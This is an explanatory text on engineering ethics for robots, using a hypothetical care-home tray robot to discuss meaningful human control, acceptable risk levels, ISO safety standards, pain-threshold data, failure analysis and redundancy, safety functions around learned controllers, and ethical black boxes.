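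Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from an account of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. On that account, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. A severe phobia can violate the first requirement by stopping someone from acting on reasons that she recognises. Brainwashing violates the second, even though the process may still respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a robot as part of the process through which people act, and they turn the two requirements into conditions called tracking and tracing, respectively.

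Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts around it, so that it would behave differently if either were different. The tray robot should detect a resident in its path and should not report one when nobody is there. If the carers' reasons change because a resident has to fast before an operation, the robot should not bring her breakfast.

A good test record does not prove that a robot meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in most of the wolf pictures. Similarly, the tray robot might stop for every resident during testing because it has learned to detect the metal tubes of walking frames. It would then drive into a resident who walked without one.

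For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the condition requires reasonable reliability rather than perfection, and the threshold depends on the setting. They suggest, for instance, that a healthcare robot should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. Changes to the surroundings can also help. Their example is separate lanes for autonomous vehicles that cannot safely deal with cyclists and pedestrians. The care home could similarly keep the tray robot out of the corridor while residents walk to lunch.

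Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. She must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that the same person meet both requirements. In a case they describe, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody meets both requirements.

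This could easily happen with the tray robot. The manufacturer's engineers may know that the distance sensor gets greasy but assume that the care home will deal with it. The shift leader may accept that she is responsible for the robot but believe that it always detects people. To meet the tracing condition, the manufacturer could train her to recognise the problem, and the management could give her the time and authority to take the robot out of service. Experiments are needed to find out whether people in her position catch errors.

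Users and designers both have duties before anything goes wrong. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, users should check that a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers should not make this check unduly difficult. A shift leader who cannot find out how the sensor fails has not necessarily neglected her duty, because the manufacturer may have neglected its own.

Neither condition explicitly requires a stop button. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a person can be in control without being nearby or acting at the time. The account therefore addresses the argument from responsibility better than the argument from harm. A tray robot could meet both conditions through good design and a well-trained shift leader, but a resident might still have no way to stop it when it comes towards her.

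### Should people leave a safer robot alone?

People who value control only for its results have a serious objection: if a robot is safer without human intervention, insisting on control will injure people for the sake of a principle. Suppose the tray robot injures one resident per 100,000 deliveries when staff leave it alone, but three when they can take over, because they sometimes grab its arm at the wrong moment. Amoroso and Tamburrini ask whether there might even be a moral and legal duty to replace human operators when machines protect people better, for example by reducing road deaths.

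If the figures were right, the manufacturer should prevent carers from taking over the arm while it moves. A duty to provide control does not require providing every kind of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar compromise in aviation. Pilots defer by default to collision avoidance systems in split-second emergencies but can override them, and there are policies on when they should.

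But somebody has to count injuries to know that the robot is safer, and keep counting, because a software update or a new floor covering could change the rate. If the rate rises, somebody must be able to withdraw the robot. The objection is therefore a reason to remove moment-to-moment control, but it still depends on people controlling whether the robot stays in use.

It also matters which results people count. The main argument for autonomous weapons is that they might reduce casualties in each battle. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that this argument assumes no significant effects elsewhere, such as a new arms race. A care home that counts only collisions could make a similar but smaller mistake if its robot has replaced the carer residents used to see at every meal.

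The objection is right about much of the case for control. In the arguments from harm and fallible specification, control is valuable because of what it prevents. The argument from autonomy and dignity is different, because a resident may refuse a robot with a perfect safety record, just as she may refuse a haircut from a hairdresser who has never hurt anyone. Control by the staff is therefore largely a means to other ends, but control by the person on whom the robot acts is partly something the staff owe her in its own right.

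### Can control serve a bad controller?

Control can also make a robot more useful to someone with bad aims. A neglectful manager could order the tray robot to park outside the bedrooms of residents who wander, so that they stay in bed and need less attention. A robot that obeys her perfectly is worse for those residents than one that keeps breaking down. In a care home, managers are likely to get most of the control, and they already have great power over people who cannot easily leave.

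Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the main point, saying that meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. Their example is a commander who carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon she knows cannot comply with the laws of war. On their account, the weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to her reasons and she understands what she is doing. The neglectful manager's robot would be under meaningful human control in the same sense.

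Removing control altogether would not help the residents. The manager could still choose the robot's instructions before switching it on, and nobody could cancel them afterwards. With control that meets the tracing condition, she is at least clearly to blame. But blame comes after the harm, so dividing control protects the residents better. A resident or her family should be able to stop the robot in her room, the manager should not be able to disable that power, and someone outside the home should be able to inspect the record of instructions.

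## How much error may a robot be allowed?

In 2012, the Japanese newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* looked into why Japan's electronics firms had no rival to the Roomba, an American robot vacuum cleaner. A Panasonic technician insisted that the company had the technology but said it could not ensure "100% safety". *From Engineering Ethics to Robot Ethics* (Honda, 2022) repeats the technician's three examples. The robot might bump into the family's Buddhist altar, knock over a candle and start a fire. It might also fall downstairs and hit someone, or trip a toddler. The company feared major liability in each case.

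No vacuum cleaner could meet that standard, since a person using an ordinary one can also knock over a candle, and a toddler can trip on its cord. Holding back its robot protected Panasonic from lawsuits but did not make homes free of accidents. Honda concludes that companies will hesitate to sell such robots unless consumers accept some risk, so manufacturers and consumers need to agree on risks and convenience.

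### Why the limit cannot be zero

Even a robot behind a fence can kill someone. Honda describes a 1981 accident at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, where a robot's fence carried an "Entry Forbidden" sign. Opening the fence would have cut the power, but a 37-year-old worker climbed over it to check a malfunction and accidentally pressed a button that started the robot's arm. The arm pushed him into a grinding machine and killed him. A care home can't fence off its tray robot, because the robot has to go where the residents are.

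Testing cannot show that a robot never fails. If the chance of a collision on each delivery is $p$, the chance of $n$ deliveries without one is $(1-p)^n$, which is about 5% when $p = 3/n$. So after 10,000 deliveries without a collision, the manufacturer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. A robot making 30 deliveries a day could still have a collision about every four months.

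Somebody therefore has to choose a limit above zero, and the choice affects some people more than others. Suppose the tray robot stops whenever its software estimates at least a 1% chance that a person is in the way. It will often stop for shadows, so lunches will get cold and carers will have to walk over and restart it. If the manufacturer raises the threshold to 20%, carers will spend less time restarting the robot, but residents who walk in the corridor will face more collisions. A resident who never leaves her bed will get a hot lunch with hardly any of that risk. Management will save staff time and bear none of the physical risk.

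### From a judgement of risk to a failure rate

Designers who follow machine-safety standards judge each hazard by how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the danger, and whether they could avoid it. ISO (2024), in a draft of its new safety standard for service robots, uses similar factors: severity, probability of occurrence and possibility of avoidance. The draft also adopts the approach of ISO 13849, a standard for the parts of control systems that keep people safe. A chart in that standard converts the designer's judgements into a required performance level, from a (the least demanding) to e.

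The tray robot could cause an injury as serious as a broken hip, and exposure is frequent because residents use the corridor all day. The chart gives level d if people can usually step aside, and level e, which allows only a tenth as many failures, if they can't. So a robot that needs level d in a warehouse where adults can move quickly might need level e in a care home.

A performance level limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously, that is, in a way that would stop it from working when somebody needed it. The tray robot's bumper fails dangerously if its switch sticks and no longer cuts the motors. The table gives the permitted range for each level and what that range would mean for a fleet of 10,000 robots, each running 4,000 hours a year.

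| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Dangerous failures per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 400 to 4,000 |
| b | 3 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 120 to 400 |
| c | 1 in 1 million to 3 in 1 million | 40 to 120 |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 4 to 40 |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0.4 to 4 |

The fleet runs for $10{,}000 \times 4{,}000 = 40$ million hours a year. At level d, one safety function in each robot produces between $40 \times 0.1 = 4$ and $40 \times 1 = 40$ dangerous failures a year across the fleet. A failure such as a stuck bumper switch injures someone only if the robot hits them before a technician finds the fault, so designers also need methods for finding and containing faults.

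At the upper end of level d, a care home with one robot can expect a dangerous failure once in 250 years, so its manager will probably never see one. The manufacturer can expect one about every nine days across all its robots. If it sells ten times as many, the total rises to 400 a year. Each resident's risk has not changed, so one could argue that the limit should stay the same. But the cost of designing a better switch is now spread over ten times as many robots, so the manufacturer has less excuse for not designing one.

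The manufacturer can also use its fleet to check its own limit. At 40 failures a year, it should expect three or four a month. If failures are independent, the chance of 12 or more in one month is only about 1 in 5,000, so a month like that is strong evidence that something has changed. Testing could hardly establish the rate before sale. By the earlier calculation, showing a rate below 1 in 1 million hours would take 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 340 years for one robot running non-stop. Engineers instead calculate the rate, largely from data on the components and how they are connected.

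These figures cover only the safety function. If a learned controller mistakes a resident for a curtain, the mistake does not count as a dangerous failure of the bumper, and the performance level does not limit how often it happens.

The level required of an industrial robot now depends on how much harm it can do. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) explains the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1. The previous edition required level d, with an architecture in which a single fault does not disable the safety function. The new one also accepts a simpler architecture at level d if there are fewer than 4.43 dangerous failures in 10 million hours, a limit that would equal about 18 a year in the fleet above. A new category of small robots, Class I, needs only level b. These robots have moving parts that weigh at most 10 kilograms, and they cannot move faster than 250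 millimetres per second or press harder than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five kilograms.

A robot that can do less harm can reasonably be allowed more failures, but even a weak arm can spill a pot of scalding tea. Ferraro and colleagues warn that anyone who builds a Class I robot into a high-risk application has to provide a safety function better than level b. They also show that combining parts may not help. If a stop function depends on a level-b stop in the robot and a level-c stop in its gripper, a designer who doesn't know their exact failure rates can claim only level b for the whole function.

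### Stopping before contact

One way to limit harm is to stop the robot before anyone touches it. In the 2016 specification ISO/TS 15066, on industrial robots that share a workspace with people, this is called speed and separation monitoring. The robot measures its distance from the nearest person and stops if that distance gets too short. With a constant approach speed and steady braking, the minimum distance is

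$$S = v_h(t_r + t_b) + v_r t_r + \tfrac{1}{2}v_r t_b + A$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ is the robot's initial speed, $t_r$ is the robot's reaction time and $t_b$ is its braking time. The person keeps walking while the robot reacts and brakes. The robot travels at $v_r$ while it reacts and averages half that speed while it brakes. The allowance $A$ covers errors in the measured positions and how far a person can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects her.

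Suppose a person walks towards the tray robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards her at 0.5. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake, and the allowances add up to 0.27 metres. In those 0.4 seconds, the person covers $1.6 \times 0.4 = 0.64$ metres. The robot covers $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$ metres before it brakes and $0.5 \times 0.3 / 2 = 0.075$ metres while it brakes. With the allowances, the total is 1.035 metres, or about 1.04.

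Most of that distance comes from the person's movement, but a slower robot still helps because it takes less time to stop. At 0.25 metres per second, with equally strong brakes, the robot stops in 0.15 seconds and the required distance falls to about 0.71 metres. A legged robot needs more room because it may fall over when it stops.

The assumed walking speed matters even more. For a resident who shuffles along at 0.5 metres per second, the original robot would need only about 0.60 metres. For a visiting child who runs at 3 metres per second, it would need about 1.60 metres, so a limit based on an adult's walking pace would not protect the child. ISO addresses this problem in a footnote to its draft for service robots, which requires anyone who uses the existing standard on approach speeds to consider whether its figures suit the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and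 children".

A strict separation limit may also make the robot useless. In a corridor 1.8 metres wide, a robot that kept 1.04 metres away from everyone would have to stop for every resident it met. The home could send the robot out only when the corridor is empty, or it could let the robot touch people but limit the force of contact.

### How hard may a robot touch someone?

ISO/TS 15066 also covers power and force limiting, which allows contact between robot and person if it stays below set limits. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, the rule is that contact must not cause stress beyond the onset of pain, and even slight injuries are unacceptable. The specification lists limits for 29 places on the body.

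According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the limits on force and pressure depend on whether the contact traps part of a person's body. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a hand or another body part, while in transient contact it only pushes the body part, which can move away. Pressure is force divided by the area of contact, and it matters most for sharp edges. The corner of a tray can hurt someone at a force that a padded bumper could apply harmlessly.

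ISO (2025) moved most of the specification's requirements into the new edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard on industrial robot applications. The new edition's annex on separation distance is normative (required), while its annex on contact limits is informative (guidance). ISO still publishes the 2016 specification, but in June 2025 it marked it for revision.

Part of the evidence for the limits comes from a study completed at the University of Mainz in 2014. The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) paid for the study and describes it in *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*. The 100 healthy volunteers were between 18 and 66 years old, and included 57 men and 40 metal workers. A machine pressed a probe against 29 places on each volunteer's body with steadily increasing force. The volunteers signalled with a button when it began to hurt, according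 to DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015).

Pain thresholds varied widely between people. At the jaw muscle, the median was 15 newtons, and the middle 80% of volunteers had thresholds between 9 and 26. At the pad of the index finger, the median was 58 newtons, and the middle 80% were between 35 and 102. Men and metal workers had higher thresholds, but age made little difference. The 12,047 measurements caused 16 bruises, or about one in 750. The bruises were all minor, but 10 of the 100 volunteers had at least one.

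Standards committees had to pick a limit from this spread of thresholds. If they had used the median for the fingertip, half the volunteers would have felt pain at or below the limit, compared with about one in ten for a limit of 35 newtons.

The results also cast doubt on the force limit for Class I robots. Ferraro and colleagues write that 50 newtons is below the onset of pain for every part of the body in the Mainz study. This is hard to reconcile with DGUV's figures, in which half the volunteers felt pain at the jaw muscle at 15 newtons or less. A robot that clamped someone's jaw with 50 newtons would probably hurt most healthy adults.

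Some researchers think the onset of pain is too strict a limit because it keeps forces so low that robots become slow and less useful. The Robot Report gives this argument and describes collision tests on volunteers at the Fraunhofer IFF research institute in Magdeburg. The argument is somewhat persuasive in a factory, where an adult might accept an occasional bump in return for an easier job. It is weaker in a care home, where the resident would feel the bump and the management would get most of the benefit of a faster robot.

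The evidence has improved since 2014, particularly on impacts. Fraunhofer IFF (2019) used a pendulum to test impacts and ran a pilot study on the onset of injury. DGUV (2019) reported that the volunteer studies, the last of which ended that October, had produced enough data to set reliable limits for clamping and impact at every body location in the specification. Fraunhofer IFF also noted in its slides that impacts to the head and neck were not allowed at the time. In a factory, a designer can often keep the robot's arm below the heads of standing workers, but the tray robot's arm works at table height, which is head height for a resident in a wheelchair or bed.

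### Would these limits protect a frail resident?

DGUV says that the Mainz results cannot readily be applied to sick people. The finding that age made little difference may not hold for care-home residents, many of whom are over 80, because the oldest volunteer was 66. No children took part, although they visit the home.

Pain may also be the wrong warning sign for a frail person. In a healthy adult, it usually begins before serious damage, but a resident with thin skin or brittle bones may be injured by a force that would only hurt a metal worker. If diabetes has damaged the nerves in her feet, she may feel nothing while the robot presses on them. Even a push too gentle to hurt anyone can make a resident fall and break her hip, and the contact limits don't cover the fall because they apply only to the force of the robot's touch.

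To help fill this gap, researchers can study accident records and laboratory models of bones and skin, since they could hardly justify testing how much pressure hurts an 85-year-old. Until they have better data, a care home shouldn't treat the factory limits as safe for its residents. It would be more cautious to use them as an upper bound and design the robot to avoid pushing people at all.

The industrial standards are not meant to cover care homes. ISO describes the people around industrial robots as "working adults", and it excludes service robots and healthcare from the scope of ISO 10218-2. The relevant standard is ISO 13482, but when ISO (2014) published the first edition, it warned that there were no exhaustive and internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits for collisions. A second edition has reached at least the final draft stage, and the testing company Intertek already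 refers to an "EN ISO 13482:2026".

### Which risks are acceptable?

There are four common tests of whether a risk is acceptable, and a robot can pass one while failing another.

The simplest test is whether the robot is as safe as a competent human carer doing the same job. Residents already face the risk that a carer will spill soup or bump into them, so a robot that does no worse adds no danger overall. This test is also easy to explain to a resident's family.

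Someone has to decide whether to compare the robot with the best carer or with a tired one after a double shift. The comparison also needs a lot of data. Suppose carers injure one resident per 100,000 deliveries. To be 95% confident that the robot does no worse, the home would need about 300,000 deliveries without an injury. That would take 100 robots 100 days if each made 30 deliveries a day.

Even if a robot and human carers have the same average error rate, their errors can also hurt different people. Carers' mistakes may be spread across all the residents, while the robot may repeatedly hit the few who use walking frames. A faulty software update could also make thousands of robots repeat the same mistake on one morning, many more errors than one tired carer could make in that time.

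A stricter test would require the robot to be safer than a human carer, perhaps ten times safer. The margin would allow for errors in the safety estimate and for failures that affect a whole fleet. It would also give residents something in return for a risk they did not choose.

The main objection is that more people can be injured while regulators wait for a much safer robot. Suppose carers make 10 million deliveries a year and injure 100 residents, and a robot now available would injure 80. If regulators wait five years for one that would injure only 10, there will be 100 more injuries in the meantime than if they had accepted the first robot. This argument is strong if the estimate of 80 is reliable, but much weaker if the estimate comes from a few months of trials in homes with unusually healthy residents.

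British safety law often requires those who create a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until any further reduction would take money, time or effort grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The courts developed this idea in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death.

Suppose a second distance sensor costs £2,000 and lasts eight years, so it costs £250 a year. It would prevent one broken hip per 500 robot-years. If society values preventing a broken hip at £100,000, the sensor provides £200 of benefit a year. The sensor would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under the British test the manufacturer should fit it, because £250 is not grossly more than £200.

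An advantage of this test is that a robot cannot pass just by matching a carer if a cheap part would make it safer. The test also gets stricter as parts get better and cheaper. But "practicable" depends on what is for sale. BSI, the British standards body, says one reason for revising ISO 13482 is that the 2014 requirements did not fully reflect the limits of the robot parts market. It makes sense not to require parts that nobody sells, but the lack of a better sensor does not make a resident any less likely to be injured.

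Used alone, the test could also permit a very dangerous robot if improvements were expensive enough. Britain's Health and Safety Executive therefore combines it with a ceiling on risk, which for members of the public is about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year.

**Acceptable to those exposed.** Honda's proposed consensus between manufacturers and consumers comes closest to this test. Its advantage is that people can weigh the risk against benefits that matter to them. One resident may accept a small risk of a fall to get her lunch without waiting for a carer, while another may prefer the carer's visit to a punctual lunch.

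However, the person who buys a robot may not be the one at risk. In Panasonic's examples, a parent might accept the risk of the vacuum cleaner, but the toddler could not, and neighbours might suffer from the fire. In the care home, the management buys the robot, some residents have dementia, and others may agree because they have nowhere else to live. People also find it hard to judge very small probabilities.

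In the 2013 Japanese version of his article, Honda suggests that robot engineers, manufacturers, citizens and government should agree on a robot ethics charter for Japan. This would include more of the people at risk, but a national charter would still be too general to settle how close the tray robot may pass to a particular resident.

The tests are more useful together than alone. For the tray robot, residents and their families could help set a limit on the risk to any one resident, including the most easily injured. The manufacturer would then have to reduce the risk below that limit as far as is reasonably practicable, and a comparison with carers would show whether the robot had made the home safer or more dangerous. Residents who cannot consent would need someone independent of the management to speak for them. The agreement would also have to state the failure rate at which the home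 must withdraw the robot, and who is responsible if the home fails to do so.

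## How do designers plan for errors before they happen?

Once a robot has a limit on how often it may fail, its designers have to keep it under that limit, and they do most of this work before any resident encounters the robot. They look for hazards, remove as many as they can by changing the design, put guards around those that remain, and warn people only about what is left. ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, prescribes this order.

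### Finding the hazards

In failure mode and effects analysis, which the American military introduced in the late 1940s, designers go through a machine part by part and ask how each part could fail, what would happen then and how anybody would notice. Many firms score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. A greasy distance sensor on the tray robot might score 8 for severity, 4 for frequency and 9 for detection, because nobody in the corridor can see that its readings are wrong. The product is 288. A dead wheel motor might score only 2, 5 and 1, because the robot just stands there. That product is 10, so the designers would deal with the sensor first.

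Multiplying the scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection can mislead designers. A failure that could kill someone but is rare and easy to detect might score $10 \times 2 \times 2 = 40$, which ranks it below a nuisance that scores $2 \times 5 \times 5 = 50$. Looking at severity on its own before multiplying is safer.

Severity also depends on where the robot works. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin, 2026) discusses robots that handle radioactive waste in gloveboxes, sealed cabinets that people normally reach into through thick gloves. In most workplaces, a robot arm that grips a sharp object badly gets only a few scratches. In a glovebox, the same mistake can cut the protective sleeve around the arm, expose its internal parts to radiation, or breach the cabinet's containment. So a manufacturer that adapts a warehouse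 robot for a care home can't just copy the severity scores from the warehouse.

A bad grip can also have many causes, such as poor lighting, a blocked camera, a noisy or broken motor, or an operator's mistake. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin point out that the remedy depends on the cause. A small correction may be enough if noise has made the arm drift, but a failed motor needs repair.

An analysis that starts from parts can easily miss accidents in which every part works. System-theoretic process analysis, which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from commands such as "drive", "stop" and "lower the arm". Analysts check four ways each command could be unsafe.

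| How a command can be unsafe | Example from the care home |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The robot does not brake for a walking frame |
| It comes in the wrong situation | The robot stops in a bedroom doorway during a fire |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The robot lowers a tray before the resident has moved her hand |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The robot stops gripping a cup before the cup is on the table |

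In the doorway example, the brakes, motors and software all work as specified, so a list of broken parts would not include it. The method also covers commands from people, such as when one carer presses "resume" on a tablet while another kneels in front of the robot to pick up a fork.

Systems-theoretic analysis doesn't produce a failure rate, so designers still need other methods to check the limits. Neither kind of analysis can find a hazard that nobody in the meeting thinks of. That is a good reason to invite carers, who know things an engineer may not, such as that residents rest their hands on the bedside table.

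### Why warnings come last

Suppose the analysis shows that the tray robot could scald someone with tea. The designers could remove the hazard by having the robot carry only drinks too cool to scald. They could guard against it with a spill-proof lid, or they could label the robot "Caution: hot liquids". The label is by far the cheapest option for the manufacturer.

But a warning prevents an injury only if the person notices it, understands it, remembers it and can act on it. Suppose a healthy visitor manages each of these steps nine times out of ten, and a resident with dementia manages each half the time. If the steps are independent, the warning works about 66% of the time for the visitor ($0.9^4$) and about 6% of the time for the resident ($0.5^4$), whereas a lid protects both equally well.

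The order matters ethically because a warning shifts the burden from the manufacturer, which knows about the hazard, employs engineers and can spread the cost of a lid over thousands of robots. The resident has none of these advantages and will suffer the burn. The warning may also give the manufacturer an excuse to blame her afterwards. The "Entry Forbidden" sign at the Kawasaki plant did not keep out a worker who knew the machinery, so a label is unlikely to protect a confused resident.

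One objection is that removing a hazard can remove something people value. A resident who has drunk hot tea from a china cup for seventy years may hate lukewarm tea in a lidded beaker. If she understands the risk, warning her and letting her choose is more respectful than giving her the beaker. The objection is a good one for residents who can make that choice, but it doesn't justify a manufacturer using a warning label instead of a lid to save money. Designers still owe people a warning about any danger they could not remove or guard against.

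### What should happen when a part breaks?

A fail-safe robot goes into its safe state when something fails. The tray robot's brakes can work this way if springs apply them and an electric current holds them off. If the battery dies, the current stops and the springs apply the brakes.

A fail-operational machine keeps working after a fault, at least long enough to reach a safe state. Aircraft need this because they can't stop in mid-air. The tray robot's arm might need it too, although its wheels don't. If the power fails while the arm is holding a pot of tea over a bed, letting the arm go limp would be dangerous, and freezing it in place would not be much safer. A small backup battery could power the arm while it moves away from the bed and lowers the pot.

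Designers often plan for errors by using redundancy, which means having more than one part for the same job. Suppose one distance sensor reads 2.0 metres and another reads 0.8. The robot's software can't determine which is right, but it can act on the shorter distance and brake. Two sensors are therefore enough for a fail-safe robot. A robot that has to carry on normally after a fault needs a third sensor so that the software can go with the majority.

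Redundant sensors add to the price of a robot and can also make it stop needlessly more often. If each of two sensors reports an obstacle that isn't there on 1 trip in 100, a robot that brakes when either one reports an obstacle will stop needlessly on about 2 trips in 100.

A watchdog timer guards against software freezes. The main program must reset this separate clock at regular intervals, and the timer cuts the motors if the program misses a reset. With a limit of 100 milliseconds, the tray robot travels at most 5 centimetres before the watchdog acts, plus its braking distance. But the watchdog doesn't check whether the program's readings are correct. If a greasy sensor makes the software wrongly record 2.0 metres of clear floor, the software still resets the clock on time.

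### Mistakes by the people who use the robot

Users make mistakes too. A carer who means to send a tray to room 12 may type 21, and a resident with a nut allergy may then get someone else's lunch. Error-tolerant design makes such mistakes impossible where it can, and otherwise makes them easy to undo or less harmful.

An interlock prevents an action until a condition is met. For example, the robot could read a tag on each tray and keep its gripper closed in the wrong room. It could also wait ten seconds before leaving the kitchen, so the carer can cancel a delivery if she notices a mistake.

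An "Are you sure?" message costs less to build but is less reliable. If the carer has to tap "yes" for each of 30 deliveries a day, she will soon do it without reading. Designers should save such messages for actions that are rare and hard to reverse.

### Several layers, one dirty lens

No single measure catches every error, so designers use several. The psychologist James Reason compared layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. An error causes harm only when it passes through a hole in every layer.

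Suppose the tray robot has three programs that look for people. The first steers around them, the second checks the planned route, and the third triggers emergency braking. If each misses 1 person in 10 and the misses are independent, all three miss the same person 1 time in 1,000 ($0.1^3$).

Now suppose that all three programs use the same camera, and that a steamed-up lens causes nine out of ten of their misses. The lens makes all three miss at once on 9 occasions in 100, so their combined miss rate is also about 9 in 100, hardly better than that of one program alone.

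Even a small shared cause of error can greatly increase the combined miss rate. If the lens accounts for only a tenth of each program's misses, it still makes all three miss together on 1 occasion in 100. The combined rate is then about 1.07 in 100, roughly ten times the original 1 in 1,000. A fourth program of the same quality using the same camera would only reduce it to about 1.01 in 100. Adding a bumper instead, one that misses 1 contact in 10, would reduce it to about 0.11 in 100, because steam does not affect a bumper. But a bumper acts only on contact, so it limits the harm without preventing the collision.

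Layers can also share a battery, a software update or a set of training data. A carer who watches the robot adds a layer that does not depend on its camera, although she may also miss some errors.

Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin apply the same multiplication to recovery. If a robot fails at a task 5% of the time and its recovery attempts also fail 5% of the time, the overall failure rate is 0.25%. They think developers focus too much on getting a single attempt right, whereas people succeed partly because they notice and repair their mistakes. Their article is a position paper without an experiment, and they present the 5% figures as a simplified example.

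The argument for designing recovery into robots is convincing, but the 0.25% failure rate is optimistic. A robot can only recover from errors it detects. If it detects half of them, the failure rate is $0.05 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.05)$, or about 2.6%, about ten times as high. The cause of the original failure may also still be there at the next attempt. In a glovebox, for example, the small, clouded windows can hide the same object from both the operator and the camera. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin say that more cameras would not solve this, and suggest looking from another angle through a clear part of the window.

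One proposed design includes a description of the task, a component that compares the robot's situation with the goal, the robot itself, and an interface. Its designers want the interface to work in both directions, because people are often the first to spot an error and should be able to report it to the robot. They also warn that people may start to ignore the robot's reports if too many are false alarms.

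In the care home, a robot could recover well from dropping a napkin. Recovering after it spills hot soup in a resident's lap would do little for her, so designers still have to prevent errors like that.

### Putting limits on a learned controller

Designers can list the main ways a switch can fail, since it mostly sticks open or closed, but they can't do this for a learned controller because it has too many possible inputs. Even for a small black-and-white camera image, 640 by 480 pixels with 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images has about 740,000 digits. "The controller chooses the wrong speed" would be a correct entry in a failure analysis, but it doesn't help predict when this will happen.

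Designers usually let the learned controller steer and put a much simpler safety function between it and the motors. The tray robot's safety function might use a laser scanner to measure the distance to the nearest object. By the earlier calculation for an approaching adult, the robot needs about 1.04 metres to stop safely from 0.5 metres per second and 0.71 metres from half that speed. The safety function could therefore allow full speed beyond 1.04 metres, allow half speed between 0.71 and 1.04 metres, and stop the robot at anything closer. It applies these limits whatever speed the controller commands.

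This function has one input and three possible outputs, so engineers can verify it without understanding the neural network. They don't have to verify it again when the manufacturer retrains the controller, as long as retraining cannot alter the function. The scanner also has to be separate from the sensors the controller uses, or one greasy film could disable both.

But a safety function only limits what it measures. The scanner can keep the robot away from a resident, but it can't detect whether the tray contains the wrong lunch or distinguish a hand on the bedside table from a folded napkin. A learned system might be able to, but then designers would be relying on the learned system for safety again. Limiting how hard the arm can press would probably be a better way to protect the hand.

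*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), a technical report, covers the use of safety functions without AI to protect people from equipment that AI controls. It also covers the use of AI inside a safety function and as a tool for designing one. The report describes risks and methods but does not set requirements. BSI still lists it as current.

A separate specification, TS 22440, is meant to provide the requirements. Part 1 will set them for the same three uses of AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project's entry at DIN, the German standards body. Part 3 will give examples of application. The specification was still a committee draft in spring 2026, and ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April. Until it is finished, manufacturers have to combine the 2024 report with older safety standards that were not written for learned controllers.

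### How ready are the newest controllers?

Many developers now build on robotic foundation models, which are controllers trained on broad data so that one model can adapt to many tasks and robots. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) rates 324 of these models on 149 criteria for industrial use. One criterion, "Supervisor Oversight & Fault Review", requires separate components that watch for faults in the robot's actions, its sensors and its operator's commands, and that call in the operator when they suspect an error. Other criteria require independent safety mechanisms, and safety rules that stay in force after retraining.

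The best model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 18 of the 149 criteria, or 12%. Fault review is one of 14 criteria on robustness and reliability, and only 17% of the models met any of the 14. Only 11 models, or 3.4%, met any of the 18 criteria on safety and compliance. Sirius-Fleet met the most of these, with 4.

Kube and colleagues also recorded whether each paper contained any evidence relevant to a criterion. For real-time safety, which requires a system to check continuously for danger and react at once, 81% of the papers contained such evidence, but only one model met the criterion. Researchers evidently know about the problem, but few have published a solution.

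These ratings warrant some caution because a language model, GPT-5.1, made them. It judged one paper against one criterion at a time and was told to answer "no" in unclear cases. Kube and colleagues compared its answers with an expert's on three papers and found 96.6% agreement. But the expert answered "yes" to only 31 of the 447 questions, so a program that always answered "no" would have agreed 93% of the time. GPT-5.1 missed 7 of the 31, which suggests that the scores may be somewhat too low. Even if the best model's true score were 50% higher, it would still meet fewer than one in five criteria.

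The survey also rated publications rather than finished robots, and a research team may leave out the safety function because it expects the manufacturer to add one. A robot with such a controller is therefore not necessarily dangerous, but the low scores suggest that a manufacturer who buys the controller for a tray robot should expect to do nearly all of the safety engineering itself.

### Learning from the errors that happen anyway

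Some errors will get past every layer, and designers can prepare for these by making sure someone can find out what happened. In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), Winfield, van Maris and colleagues present a draft standard for what such a device would store. They consider it irresponsible to deploy a social robot, one designed to interact with people, without an ethical black box.

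The recorder stores what the robot sensed, what its motors were told to do and actually did, and what its software decided and, ideally, why. Every record has a date and time. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. The draft also requires the name and contact details of a responsible person, which would help an injured resident's daughter just as the British group's proposed register would.

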